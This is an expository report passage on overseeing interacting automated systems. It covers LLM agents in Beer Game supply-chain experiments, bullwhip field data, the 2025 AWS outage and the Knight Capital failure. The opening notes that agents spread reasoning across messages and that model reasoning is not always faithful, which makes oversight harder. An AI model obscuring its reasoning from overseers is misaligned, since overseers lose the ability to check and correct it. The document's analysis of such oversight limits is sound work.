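Language-model agents may spread the reasoning behind one decision over many messages, so it takes effort to work out how the group reached its conclusion even if an overseer can read each message. A model's written reasoning is also not always a faithful account of how it chose its action, although it remains one of the best sources an overseer has.

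These claims have different kinds of support:

| Obstacle | Main support |
|---|---|
| Records split between systems | Analysis of how agents store and pass on information |
| Harm with no decisive step | Conceptual analysis; simple mathematical models show that it can happen |
| Decisions faster than review | Earlier research on people and automation, applied by analysis to groups of agents |
| Reasoning spread over many handoffs | Analysis, supported by research on how faithfully models explain themselves |

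*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites two studies of the agents themselves. Cemri and colleagues found that poor coordination between agents caused about a third of failures in multi-agent systems. Barrak tested a chain of agents that planned, carried out and criticised a task. A flawed plan at the start was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

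A company might respond by having another model do the checking. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A second model can therefore miss the same error as the first. None of these experiments tested whether a human overseer could find a feedback loop between ordering, pricing and capacity systems.

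### What complete records could change

Some of the difficulty of overseeing these systems comes from their design, which a single organisation can change. It can require all its systems to use the same clock and product codes, and to record what each one read, decided and changed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats missing records and hard-to-find errors largely as record-keeping problems, and recommends controls that include logging the whole chain of decisions.

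With complete records, an engineer could also replay the weeks in which the two stock corrections produced growing swings, first without the pricing system and then without the ordering system. The swings would die out both times, which would show that the company needs to change how the systems work together, even though no single decision was wrong.

A replay is harder when the loop depends on how customers respond. The logs record how many chairs people bought at the discounted price, but not how many they would have bought at full price, so the engineer has to estimate that number. Language-model agents may also decide differently on each run, so the company would have to repeat the replay many times and compare the range of outcomes.

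Logs also don't reduce the amount that people have to review. A company may be able to reconstruct every decision after a bad month even though nobody noticed the problem in the first week. To notice it that early, someone has to be responsible for the systems' combined result and have time to look at it, rather than approving each system's decisions one at a time.

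## Experiments with language-model agents running a supply chain

Language-model agents may place different orders each time they receive the same figures. Researchers have had such agents play the Beer Game to see how much this variation matters.

### Thirty runs of the same supply chain

Long and colleagues assigned one agent to each of the four roles, from retailer to factory. Every week, each agent received a short text listing its stock, its backlog, the order it had to fill, its own last order and its last delivery. It replied with the number of cases it wanted to order. Costs and customer demand were the same as in Sterman's version of the game.

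All four agents in a chain used the same model. The researchers ran each chain 30 times for 25 weeks, with the same customers, rules and instructions each time. In the table, spread is the standard deviation of total cost as a percentage of the mean.

| Model | Mean cost | Worst run | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

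With GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick, the worst run cost more than twice the average. Runs with Qwen-3 4B, a small model that companies can download and retrain, cost less and varied less, but the worst still cost 80% more than the average. Nothing outside the agents changed between runs, so these differences came from the agents' decisions.

### The comparison with students

The human baseline came from more than 100 Georgia Tech students, who played the game in teams. In the best setup, the agents' average cost in a 20-week game was 80% below the student average. However, the student average is a poor benchmark because a few teams had very high costs. Long and colleagues excluded one team that ran up costs of 208,920. The other 11 averaged 3,207, but four of them spent more than 4,700 and the median team spent 1,735.

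GPT-5 mini spent an average of 2,142 in the 20-week game without any extra help, 33% below the students' average but 23% above their median. Qwen-3 4B averaged 728, far below both student figures, although the best student team spent 696. The 25-week game has only six usable student results. Their median of 3,528 is also lower than the averages for GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick.

Comparing the agents with students may not matter much, since earlier research found that students and managers get similar results in the Beer Game. The lack of a comparison with an ordinary ordering program matters more. In Sterman's experiment, the average team spent ten times as much as four simulated players following one simple rule. If that ratio held for the Georgia Tech teams, agents that cut the students' costs by 80% would still spend twice as much as the simple rule. This is only a rough guide, because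 the two games differ in length and delays.

### Agent bullwhip

The classic bullwhip effect compares the orders of different stages within one run. Agent bullwhip compares the same week across many runs, and is the growth of differences between runs upstream and over time. If *q* is the order that stage *k* places in week *t*, Long and colleagues measure the growth from one stage to the next as

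*Ψₖ(t) = variance of q at stage k in week t ÷ variance of q at stage k−1 in week t*

and the growth from one week to the next as

*Φₖ(t) = variance of q at stage k in week t+1 ÷ variance of q at stage k in week t*

Both variances are across runs, and a ratio above 1 means the differences are growing. Suppose that in week 15 of four runs the retailer orders 7, 8, 8 and 9 cases, and the wholesaler orders 4, 8, 8 and 12. The variances are 0.5 and 8, so *Ψ* is 16. The first ratio compares the wholesaler with the retailer because customers order the same amount in every run, so their variance is zero.

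Across the 30 runs with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders varied little, the wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied most. The variation also grew over the weeks at each stage, even though the agents received feedback on their costs. An unusually large order changes the stock, backlog and deliveries that the agents see in later weeks, so a small difference early in the game leads to different decisions later.

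### Separating demand from decisions

In a real supply chain, orders vary both because customers change what they buy and because the agents respond inconsistently. A standard formula, the law of total variance, separates the two:

*Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)]*

*D* is the pattern of customer demand. The first term, the demand-driven part, measures how much the agent's average order changes from one demand pattern to another. The second term, the decision-driven part, measures how much its orders differ between runs with the same demand.

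Suppose a retailer's agent orders an average of 100 chairs in a quiet season and 140 in a busy one, and the seasons are equally likely. In either season, its orders vary between runs with a standard deviation of 30. The demand-driven variance is 20² = 400 and the decision-driven variance is 30² = 900, for a total of 1,300. Better demand data could help with the demand-driven variance but would not reduce the larger, decision-driven variance if the agent remained equally inconsistent.

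To isolate the variation caused by the agents' decisions, Long and colleagues had customers order exactly four cases every week in every run. The agents' orders still differed substantially, and the differences again increased over time and with each step up the chain. A company could therefore see erratic factory orders even when its customers buy the same amount every week.

A simplified mathematical model in the same study gives an idea of how fast such differences can grow. Each stage follows an order-up-to rule with a smoothed forecast, but its target is a little too high or too low each week by a random amount. If the target is five cases too high in one week and correct the next, the stage orders five too many and then five too few. Errors with variance *σ²* in the target therefore produce a variance of 2*σ²* in that stage's own orders. The next stage treats these orders as demand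 and amplifies them by a factor *Γ*, so at stage *k* the decision-driven variance is at least

*2σ² (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹)*

With a lead time of three weeks and a forecast that gives the latest week a weight of 2/7, *Γ* is about 3.57, which matches the amplification from Chen and colleagues' formula for exponential smoothing. If the error in each stage's target has a standard deviation of five cases, orders vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 7 cases at the retailer, and at least 15 at the wholesaler, 29 at the distributor and 56 at the factory.

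Slower forecasts reduce *Γ* towards 1, so changes in demand pass up the chain with little amplification. But each stage still adds its own errors to those from the stages below. In the example, the standard deviation at the factory would still be about 14 cases. A company could therefore eliminate the classic bullwhip effect and still have this accumulation of errors. The model assumes that errors are independent from week to week and that orders can be negative, so it is better at explaining the mechanism than at predicting the size of the effect.

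### Why voting did not help

A common way to make a language model's output more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers per order. The orders still differed widely between runs, and some were still extreme. Using the median instead gave similar results.

The 100 votes should have removed most of the differences if they came mainly from chance in how the model words each answer. The researchers conclude that the agents lack a stable ordering policy and make systematic errors, such as overreacting to backlogs or neglecting stock already on the way. A systematic error alone would produce the same bad orders in every run, but it can magnify any small difference that remains between runs. For example, with the ordering rule that ignored garden chairs already on the way, a gap of one chair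 between two runs would grow to two and then four.

Small differences could remain after a vote if a model is almost evenly split between two answers. An agent that would order 8 cases about half the time and 20 cases the other half may give either answer after 100 votes. One such decision early in the game would be enough to make two runs diverge.

### Caps, shared data and wording

The researchers also tried several changes that need no retraining. One was a guardrail, a budget that an agent's orders could not exceed. Another was an orchestrator, an extra agent that saw the whole chain and passed selected information to the others but made no decisions. They also reworded the agents' objective from minimising total costs to minimising the weighted average of backlog and holding costs. The table gives mean costs in the 20-week game.

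| Setup | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen-3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 7,093 | 2,142 | 2,080 | 728 |
| Reworded objective | 3,956 | 2,620 | 1,758 | 1,236 |
| Current customer demand shared | 4,383 | 1,765 | 1,559 | 678 |
| Budget cap | 4,351 | 1,608 | 1,235 | 708 |
| Cap and shared demand | not reported | 1,596 | 1,063 | 652 |

The budget cap reduced costs by 39% for GPT-4o mini, 25% for GPT-5 mini, 41% for Llama 4 Maverick and 3% for Qwen-3 4B. It stopped agents from placing huge orders after running out of stock. It also reduced the spread of Llama 4 Maverick's costs from 46% to 37%.

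Sharing the current week's customer demand cut every model's costs, by 38%, 18%, 25% and 7% in the same order. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of how much demand varied helped the older GPT-4o mini much more, cutting its costs by 69%. The newer models did worse with the extra data than with current demand alone. Sharing data on inventory position or pipeline stock brought little benefit and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

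The new wording raised costs by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for Qwen-3 4B, and lowered them by 15% for Llama 4 Maverick. These figures do not support Long and colleagues' description of its effect on advanced models as negligible. The Qwen figures are somewhat uncertain, because the appendix lists them under an older model, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. Even so, changing a few words can affect costs more than a budget cap does, and a company that edits its agents' instructions should test the agents again.

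The cap was more useful for Qwen-3 4B in the 25-week game. It reduced the mean cost by 22% and the cost of the worst run by 45%, and it narrowed the spread from 26% to 12%. A company that looked only at average costs in a shorter trial might have concluded that the same cap had little value.

The researchers set this cap at twice total customer demand, which they knew in advance would be 184 cases over the 25 weeks. A retailer has to estimate demand, so its cap may be too loose to give much protection or too tight to let the agents respond to a real increase in sales.

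### Training on simulated supply chains

Long and colleagues also retrained Qwen-3 4B by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out decisions and training makes the successful ones more likely. They used a method called group relative policy optimisation, which works as follows:

1. The current model plays a group of simulated games.
2. The program scores each order by the costs that follow it, from that week to the end of the game.
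3. It compares this score with the scores for the same role and week in the other games, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model to make orders with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, while keeping the model close to its original version.

For example, suppose the wholesaler's costs from week 10 onwards are 200, 240, 260 and 300 in four games. The average is 250 and the standard deviation is about 36, so the order in the lowest-cost game scores +1.4 and the order in the highest-cost game scores −1.4. Comparing games avoids the need to estimate the value of each combination of stock, backlog and deliveries, which is difficult when the effects of an order appear weeks later.

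The researchers trained the model on customer demand that varied randomly around an average that changed from game to game, then tested it on the standard pattern of four cases followed by eight. In the 30 test runs, mean cost fell from 1,585 to 952, the spread from 26% to 13%, and the worst run from 2,847 to 1,353. No agent ordered 100 cases or more in any week, even without a cap. The trained model still generates its answers partly by chance, so the smaller spread also supports the view that the earlier differences came mostly from poor ordering policies.

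| Qwen-3 4B, 25 weeks | Mean cost | Worst run | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Budget cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Training with one shared model | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Training produced the lowest costs, but the cap made runs about as consistent, relative to their mean, as training did. Using both brought only a small further gain. A cap also works with models such as GPT-5 mini, whose parameters customers cannot access for this kind of training.

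### Why training each stage separately failed

The successful training used one model for all four roles. Each agent saw only its own stage during the game, but the shared model learned from the experience of all four. The researchers then trained a separate model for each stage, using only that stage's own costs. Results varied slightly less between runs, but the agents still placed extreme orders, and the chain performed worse than with the untrained model. A cap reduced the cost of the worst runs but did not make up for the poor training.

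The researchers conclude that agents trained on local goals do not learn to work well as a chain. A wholesaler, for example, can protect itself from backlog by ordering more, and the factory bears the cost of the resulting swings. But the experiment does not prove that local goals were the cause of the failure. The best of the four scoring methods tried with the shared model also judged each agent by its own costs. The failed version differed in that it trained four models that did not learn from each other's experience.

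The four models also had to adapt to each other while all of them were changing, which can itself cause problems. For example, a forecasting system and an ordering system might both retrain to remove the same surplus and together create a shortage. Training four separate models on the supply chain's total cost would help to distinguish these explanations.

Many companies would set up their agents much like the failed version, with each department training its own agent on its own data and performance measure. The results suggest that these companies should at least train the agents on the departments' combined records and test the agents together. The companies may not need to abolish departmental scores, since the best training run used an equivalent.

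A single company is well placed to combine this data because it owns all of it. But one shared model may not work as well for a retailer as it did in the Beer Game. All four roles in the game involve the same decision, so what the model learns in the wholesaler role also helps it in the factory role. Pricing and ordering are different decisions, so a model would learn less about one from data on the other.

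### Good averages and unreliable runs

The same research group had presented its first results more optimistically in 2025. In the *Harvard Business Review* article *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues wrote that systems built on models such as GPT-5 and Llama 4 "overcame the bullwhip effect", and that good supply chain management was becoming a "plug-and-play capability". Their best setup at the time used Llama 4 Maverick and had costs 67% below the student average.

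The article also reported that costs varied between identical runs by 13% to 46% of the mean, and that they varied most with Llama 4 Maverick, the model used in the best setup. It recommended guardrails and small pilots. But it focused mostly on average costs, while the 2026 paper treats the differences between runs as a reason not to use the agents without safeguards or further training.

These results are compatible because an average over 30 runs can hide large differences between runs. GPT-5 mini's chain cost 3,927 on average but 8,644 in one run. This variation matters to a retailer because it goes through each season only once. Good and bad runs may partly cancel out if it sells thousands of products, but this helps less if all its agents use the same model and overreact to the same event.

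A model with lower costs is not always more consistent. In the 20-week game, the older GPT-4o mini had the smallest spread, at 13%, but its costs were more than three times as high as GPT-5 mini's. An upgrade that cuts average costs may therefore make the results of any single season harder to predict in percentage terms.

The student teams' costs varied even more, from 1,583 to 14,755 in the 25-week game, even without the excluded team. But each team was made up of different people, so a company could choose a good team and keep it. The agents' runs differed even with the same model, instructions and demand.

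### One better agent in a weaker team

In a real company, some departments will use newer models than others. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, tested such mixtures in the Beer Game. The weaker models were DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1. The stronger ones were DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Each team played 32 games of 20 weeks, with customers ordering between 0 and 8 cases at random.

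Orders became more variable further up the chain in every team. A stronger agent at the retailer, which sees customer demand directly, made orders somewhat steadier. But a single stronger agent at the wholesaler, distributor or factory lowered its own costs while raising the whole chain's costs above those of a team with only weaker agents. A department that tested a new model by its own results could therefore report a success even though the company's total costs had risen.

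Jiang and colleagues give two reasons. All the agents gave pipeline stock too little weight, as people do, and an upstream agent also receives orders that its customers have already distorted. A more capable agent can respond more strongly to this misleading information. The researchers also describe the agents as self-interested, but this probably reflects the instructions as much as the models, since each agent's instructions were to minimise the cost of its own stock and backlog.

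The harmful pattern disappeared when every agent could see the stock and backlog of all four stages. The table gives the average total costs of teams whose four agents all used the same model.

| Team | Agents see only their own stage | Agents see all stages |
|---|---|---|
| Four DeepSeek-V3 agents | 751 | 585 |
| Four DeepSeek-R1 agents | 487 | 407 |
| Four GPT-4.1 agents | 642 | 586 |
| Four GPT-5 agents | 567 | 412 |

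These results seem to contradict those of Long and colleagues, who found that stock data often made matters worse. The two studies used different models, demand patterns and ways of sharing. The table is also harder to interpret because agents that could see all stages were told to make "globally optimal decisions", while the others had to decide from their own stage alone. The instruction may therefore account for part of the improvement.

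The same study tested a simple rule that adjusts its stock target to recent demand and counts incoming deliveries. The rule produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect. Jiang and colleagues treat this as a shortcoming because they were looking for programs that imitate people, but it would be useful to a company that wants steady orders.

### Sharing between neighbours and negotiating

A company may be unable to connect all its systems at once. In *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, a three-page conference paper from the same group, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared full information sharing, no sharing, and sharing between only two neighbouring stages. They tested each of the three neighbouring pairs, and used DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen 2.5-32B and Llama 3.1-8B. They report that sharing between two stages brought benefits comparable to full sharing, but the paper gives no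 cost figures to show how close the results were.

They also replaced two agents in a team of Llama agents with stronger ones that shared information. The mixed team's orders became steadier, about as steady as those of an all-Qwen team. A single stronger agent upstream had done harm, but this test both added a second stronger agent and let the two see each other's data. A retailer upgrading its systems gradually might do better to upgrade two linked systems together and connect their data, although the evidence for this is thin.

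The agents in these experiments influence each other only through orders, deliveries and shared data. Agents could also discuss an order before placing it. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Jannelli and colleagues (2026) on agents that try to reduce the bullwhip effect by reaching a consensus. Such discussions could prevent some misunderstandings, but they would also be another way for one agent's mistaken belief to spread to the others.

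### Different supply chains, different winners

The Beer Game has one supplier for each stage and fixed delivery times. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models in a wider range of simulations. In one, a single business orders stock without knowing how long deliveries will take. In another, small warehouses can order from a central warehouse or directly from the manufacturer. A third offers a choice between a normal supplier and a faster, more expensive one. The table gives the average cost per period, which is comparable only within a column.

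| Model | Beer Game | Uncertain delivery times | Two levels of warehouses | Two suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7 | 794 | 1,048 | 1,007 |
| GPT-4o | 15.1 | 1,090 | 1,498 | 1,376 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.7 | 332 | 879 | 657 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 21.3 | 649 | 1,779 | 1,039 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 30.4 | 542 | 1,549 | 773 |

GPT-4o had nearly the lowest supply-chain costs in the Beer Game but the highest when delivery times were uncertain. GPT-4.1 ranked third in the Beer Game and first in every other scenario. A company therefore cannot safely use Beer Game results to choose a model for its own supply chain.

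All five models amplified variation in orders in the Beer Game. Zhao and colleagues measured this as the standard deviation of orders at one stage divided by that at the stage below. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite had the highest ratios, 19 and 29, even though it made good decisions when acting alone. In a separate task with a single decision-maker and no supply chain, it was the only model whose orders were not pulled away from the most profitable quantity towards average demand.

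Sharing information about the other stages reduced the two ratios for Qwen-2.5-72B from 14 to 4 and from 23 to 11. GPT-4o's ratio fell almost to zero, but the researchers do not consider this a success because the agent had begun to copy its partners. An overseer who looked only for large swings would have missed this problem.

### How far the results reach

Some researchers use these agents as stand-ins for people, which would let a company simulate how its planners might react to a new system. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, repeated nine published experiments on operations decisions with language models in place of the participants, including Croson and Donohue's test of sharing stock data. The models often reproduced the direction of an effect, but the range of their responses frequently differed from the human range. A simulation with agents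 might therefore show correctly that sharing data helps but give a wrong estimate of how bad the worst month could be.

The models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, also date from the summer of 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones. In the experiments by Long and colleagues, newer models usually had much lower average costs, so current models may well do better. It is unclear whether they would also be more consistent, since the steadiest model in the 20-week game was an old one and the least steady was a newer one.

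The roles in these simulations are much more alike than the systems in a real company. *AIM-Bench* adds more complicated supply networks, but its agents also decide only how much to order. No separate agent forecasts demand, sets prices or plans warehouse space. In all these supply chains, the researchers fixed the pattern of customer demand, so the agents could not affect it or create a loop through customers like the one between the retailer's markdowns and its chair orders.

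## Field data and incident reports from systems in use

Company accounts and shop records show how much orders vary in real supply chains. Incident reports are rarer, but they describe step by step how automated systems within the same company disrupted each other.

### Orders and sales across whole industries

*In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) examined US data on whole industries. It counted an industry as amplifying if the goods flowing into it varied more than its sales. Wholesale industries amplified, but retail industries generally did not, and neither did most manufacturing industries.

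Cachon and colleagues' result depended heavily on how they treated seasonal changes. Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, report that 39 of the 75 industries amplified variation in demand when the data included seasonal changes. The number rose to 61 when those changes were removed.

A toy maker can predict the Christmas rise in sales and build up stock all year, so its production varies less than its sales. This smoothing can outweigh any overreaction to unexpected changes. A supplier has to cope with all the variation in its customers' orders, so it needs figures that include seasonal variation for planning. Seasonally adjusted figures are more useful for finding a loop that overreacts to new data.

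### The same question for single companies

Bray and Mendelson used quarterly accounts from 1974 to 2008 for a final sample of 4,297 US public companies. Orders varied more than sales at 65% of the companies, even with seasonal variation included. The variance of orders exceeded the variance of demand by an average of 15.8% and a median of 6.7%. Only 24% of the companies had a figure between half and twice the average.

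To find out why their results differed from those for industries, Bray and Mendelson combined companies into larger and larger groups:

| Data grouped by | Average excess of order variance over demand variance |
|---|---|
| Single company | 15.8% |
| Narrow industry | 5.5% |
| Broader industry | 1.2% |
| Broadest industry | −1.7% |

The effect disappears because seasonal changes hit all the companies in an industry together, while many other changes affect only one company and cancel out in the total. Suppose ten identical companies each have a demand variance of 100, half from the seasons and half from chance events that affect only that company. Each company halves the seasonal part by producing early and doubles the chance part by overreacting, so its orders have a variance of 125.

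Adding up the ten companies multiplies the variance of the seasonal part by 100 but that of the chance part by only 10. The variance is then 5,500 for the industry's demand and only 3,500 for its orders, so the industry seems to smooth demand even though every company in it amplifies it.

### One supermarket chain, day by day

Aggregating data over time can also hide the effect. Yao, Duan and Huo, in *On empirically estimating bullwhip effects*, studied 71 large stores of a Chinese supermarket chain and the distribution centre that supplied them. The chain owned the stores and the centre, but each store decided its own orders. The data covered 487 fast-selling products over seven months of 2011.

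The stores did not record sales lost to empty shelves, so Yao and colleagues estimated the variance of true demand from the sales records. They also compared orders directly with recorded sales.

| Data added up over | Order variance ÷ estimated demand variance | Order variance ÷ recorded sales variance |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 7.70 | 20.64 |
| One week | 1.55 | 13.31 |
| Two weeks | 1.09 | 12.97 |
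| Four weeks | 0.66 | 9.95 |

If a shop sells 10 boxes of tea a day and orders 70 every Monday, its daily orders jump between 0 and 70, but its weekly orders never change. The distribution centre still has to load 70 boxes on Monday. The demand measure matters as much as the period, because the four-week data show no amplification relative to estimated demand but almost tenfold amplification relative to recorded sales.

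When Yao and colleagues asked about the bullwhip effect, the distribution centre's supply chain manager knew of it but had never worried about it. The researchers' figures suggest that it did some harm. For each product in a store, a bullwhip ratio lower by 1 was associated with about $26 less stock and 0.15 fewer days out of stock over a year. This correlation does not prove that steadier orders would bring those improvements.

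### Who or what placed the orders

None of these measurements can separate the effect of automated decisions from that of human ones. Bray and Mendelson inferred each company's orders from its accounts by adding the change in its inventory to the cost of the goods it sold. If a company sold goods that had cost it $100 million and its inventory grew by $10 million, they counted orders of $110 million. The accounts do not show whether a planner or a program chose that amount, or whether a planner changed the program's choice.

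Average amplification was a third lower after 1995 than before. Bray and Mendelson chose that year because economists often treat it as the start of the information age. Better software may have helped, but the study does not compare companies that automated their ordering with companies that did not. Its data also end in 2008, long before language-model agents.

Quarterly accounts are also too coarse to reveal many feedback loops. A stock oscillation that repeats every six weeks, like the one in the simplest delay model, completes about two cycles in a quarter and mostly cancels out. The supermarket's daily records could reveal such oscillations, but an investigator would also need to know which system made each decision and what data it used. Incident reports sometimes include this information.

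### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had an outage at its Northern Virginia data centres from 11:48 p.m. on 19 October 2025 to 2:20 p.m. the next day, Pacific time. It began in the system that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how several automated systems, each with a sensible purpose, prolonged the outage after engineers had repaired the addresses.

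Two kinds of component managed the addresses. A planner monitored the servers that handle traffic and regularly wrote a new plan for which of them each address should point to. Three enactors, which worked independently so that one could fail without stopping the others, put the plans into effect. That night one enactor was unusually slow:

1. The slow enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but had to retry several addresses.
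2. The planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans, and a faster enactor applied one of them to every address.
3. The slow enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its check was by then out of date.
4. The faster enactor had finished and started a clean-up, which deleted plans much older than its own. One of these was the plan that the slow enactor had just put into use.

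The deletion left the address record empty, so no program could find the database. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented every enactor from applying another plan until engineers repaired it by hand. AWS attributes the failure to a race condition, an error that occurs only when events happen in a particular order. The check for newer plans worked when an enactor finished quickly, as enactors normally did.

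| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The database's address record becomes empty |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers trace the outage to the address system |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers have restored the addresses; server leases fail to recover |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and start restarting the lease managers |
| 5:28 a.m. | All machines have leases again |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects failing health checks on load balancers |
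| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off the load balancers' automatic failover |
| 10:36 a.m. | New servers start normally |
| 2:09 p.m. | Engineers switch automatic failover back on |

### Leases that expired in the queue

AWS rents out virtual servers that run on its physical machines. A group of management programs holds a lease on each machine and renews it every few minutes by checking the machine's state. Those checks depended on DynamoDB. For more than two and a half hours, the leases slowly expired. Servers already running kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

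When the database came back at 2:25 a.m., the lease managers tried to renew all the expired leases at once. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

AWS doesn't say how long the queues were, but a hypothetical example shows how this happens. Suppose a manager can handle 100 requests a minute and a request expires after five minutes. A queue of 400 clears without trouble. If 5,000 machines send requests at once, the manager completes the first 500 and the other 4,500 expire. If those 4,500 machines all retry, the new queue takes 45 minutes to work through, so most of their requests expire again.

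AWS had no established procedure for this situation. The engineers tried several other measures before they limited the incoming work and restarted selected managers, which emptied the queues. About an hour and a quarter later, the managers had restored every lease.

### Health checks that removed healthy servers

The recovery caused the next problem, because every new server needs network settings before it can communicate, and the program that distributes them had a large backlog. Load balancers, which spread incoming traffic over many servers, began to use new servers before their settings had arrived. A separate system checks the load balancers and the servers behind them, and removes any that fail the check from service.

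Some checks alternated between failing and passing even though the equipment was healthy. As a result, servers were repeatedly removed and returned, which gave the checking system more work and slowed it down. The delayed checks triggered automatic failover, which directs traffic away from a whole group of data centres. For some customers, the remaining servers could not carry the load.

Failover is a protective mechanism, but in this case it was removing working capacity. Engineers switched it off at 9:36 a.m., almost three hours after monitoring detected the failing checks. The healthy servers returned to service and the additional connection errors stopped.

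AWS ran all these systems, so its engineers could stop any of them, but they first had to work out which one to stop. The servers were failing their health checks, so an engineer who trusted the checks would have had good reason to leave failover on.

A smaller failure that night shows how a fallback can miss bad data. AWS's support website moved to another region as planned. It was designed to bypass the system that supplies account data only if that system stopped responding. Instead, the system sent invalid responses, which led the website to lock out legitimate customers.

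### Amazon's remedies

AWS switched off the planner and the enactors worldwide. It said it would fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans before turning them on again. It also said it would test how the lease managers recover, and improve the systems that distribute data to servers so that they limit incoming work based on queue length.

For the load balancers, AWS is adding what it calls velocity control, a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. A load balancer can still quickly remove a few broken servers. If the checks wrongly report that many servers have failed, most of the capacity stays in service while people investigate. But the limit also slows removal when many servers really have failed.

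AWS announced these plans soon after the outage, and the summary includes no results from them. The summary is also the company's account of its own failure. It gives precise times but no figures for the load on the lease managers or the checking system, so outsiders cannot calculate how strongly either loop amplified the problem.

### Failures that continue after their cause has gone

Engineers had repaired the database's addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the leases did not recover until the engineers also cleared the queues. Computer scientists call this a metastable failure. *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, by Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, defines it as a "self-sustaining congestive collapse" that a temporary strain triggers and that continues after the strain ends. AWS's summary also describes the state of the lease managers as congestive collapse, though it does not use the word "metastable".

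*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and AWS, found by searching hundreds of public incident reports. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the decade before the study were metastable. Some of the 22 are only plausible examples, because the reports left out details needed to confirm them.

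A metastable failure needs a trigger, such as a burst of traffic or a faulty update that reduces the system's capacity. It also needs a sustaining effect, which is a feedback loop that keeps the system overloaded. In more than half of the incidents, this loop involved retries, in which a program that gets no answer sends its request again.

Suppose a service can complete 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. A short burst of traffic leaves 200 requests waiting. If the service still completes 100 a second, the backlog shrinks by 20 a second and disappears after ten seconds.

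But an overloaded service often wastes effort on requests whose senders have already given up and tried again. If it completes only 50 useful requests a second, the backlog grows by 30 a second, even though customers are sending no more than before the burst, so waiting will not help. If engineers block enough requests that only 20 arrive each second, the backlog shrinks by 30 a second until the service can work normally again. In over 55% of the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied, operators directly reduced the load, for example by dropping requests.

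Companies accept the risk of such failures because running close to the limit is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, a fast store of recent answers, handles 90% of the traffic, so the company can serve 3,000 requests a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database. A retailer takes a similar risk when it cuts its safety stock because its forecasts have been good. A supply problem that the old stock would have absorbed can then start a cycle of shortages and large orders.

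Bugs and mistakes by engineers triggered around 45% of the incidents. Fixing a bug removes one trigger, but the loop that sustains the failure remains, and something else can set it off. Outages most often lasted between four and ten hours, and the longest lasted over three days. These figures describe failures severe enough for a public report, so they probably overstate how long metastable failures usually last.

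### Knight Capital's missing feedback

A loop can also cause harm by breaking. The trading firm Knight Capital used a program called a router to send its customers' share orders to the stock exchanges. The router split each order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop sending them once the whole order had gone through. On 1 August 2012, part of the router did not stop. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a regulatory order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains why.

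Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the part that counted completed shares to an earlier point in the program and did not retest the old function. In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on the old function, so when orders with this signal reached the eighth server, the old code ran without its counter.

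Another part of Knight's system recorded that the 212 customer requests were complete, but this information did not reach the router, so the eighth server kept sending orders for them. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of almost 19,000 per request. It ended up with billions of dollars' worth of shares it did not want and lost over $460 million.

The ordering system did not count garden chairs already on the way, but it stopped buying when the first delivery reached the shelf. Knight's server received no equivalent signal, so nothing in its own rules would have stopped it.

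Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and named the error. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Senior staff saw large positions build up at the opening, but the positions were in an account that also held shares from other sources, which made the cause hard to identify. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that would stop the router. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. Its figures also lagged when trading was heavy.

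The SEC found that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. One of Knight's trading groups already had a control that automatically shut down certain strategies when losses passed a limit, so the firm knew how to build one. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

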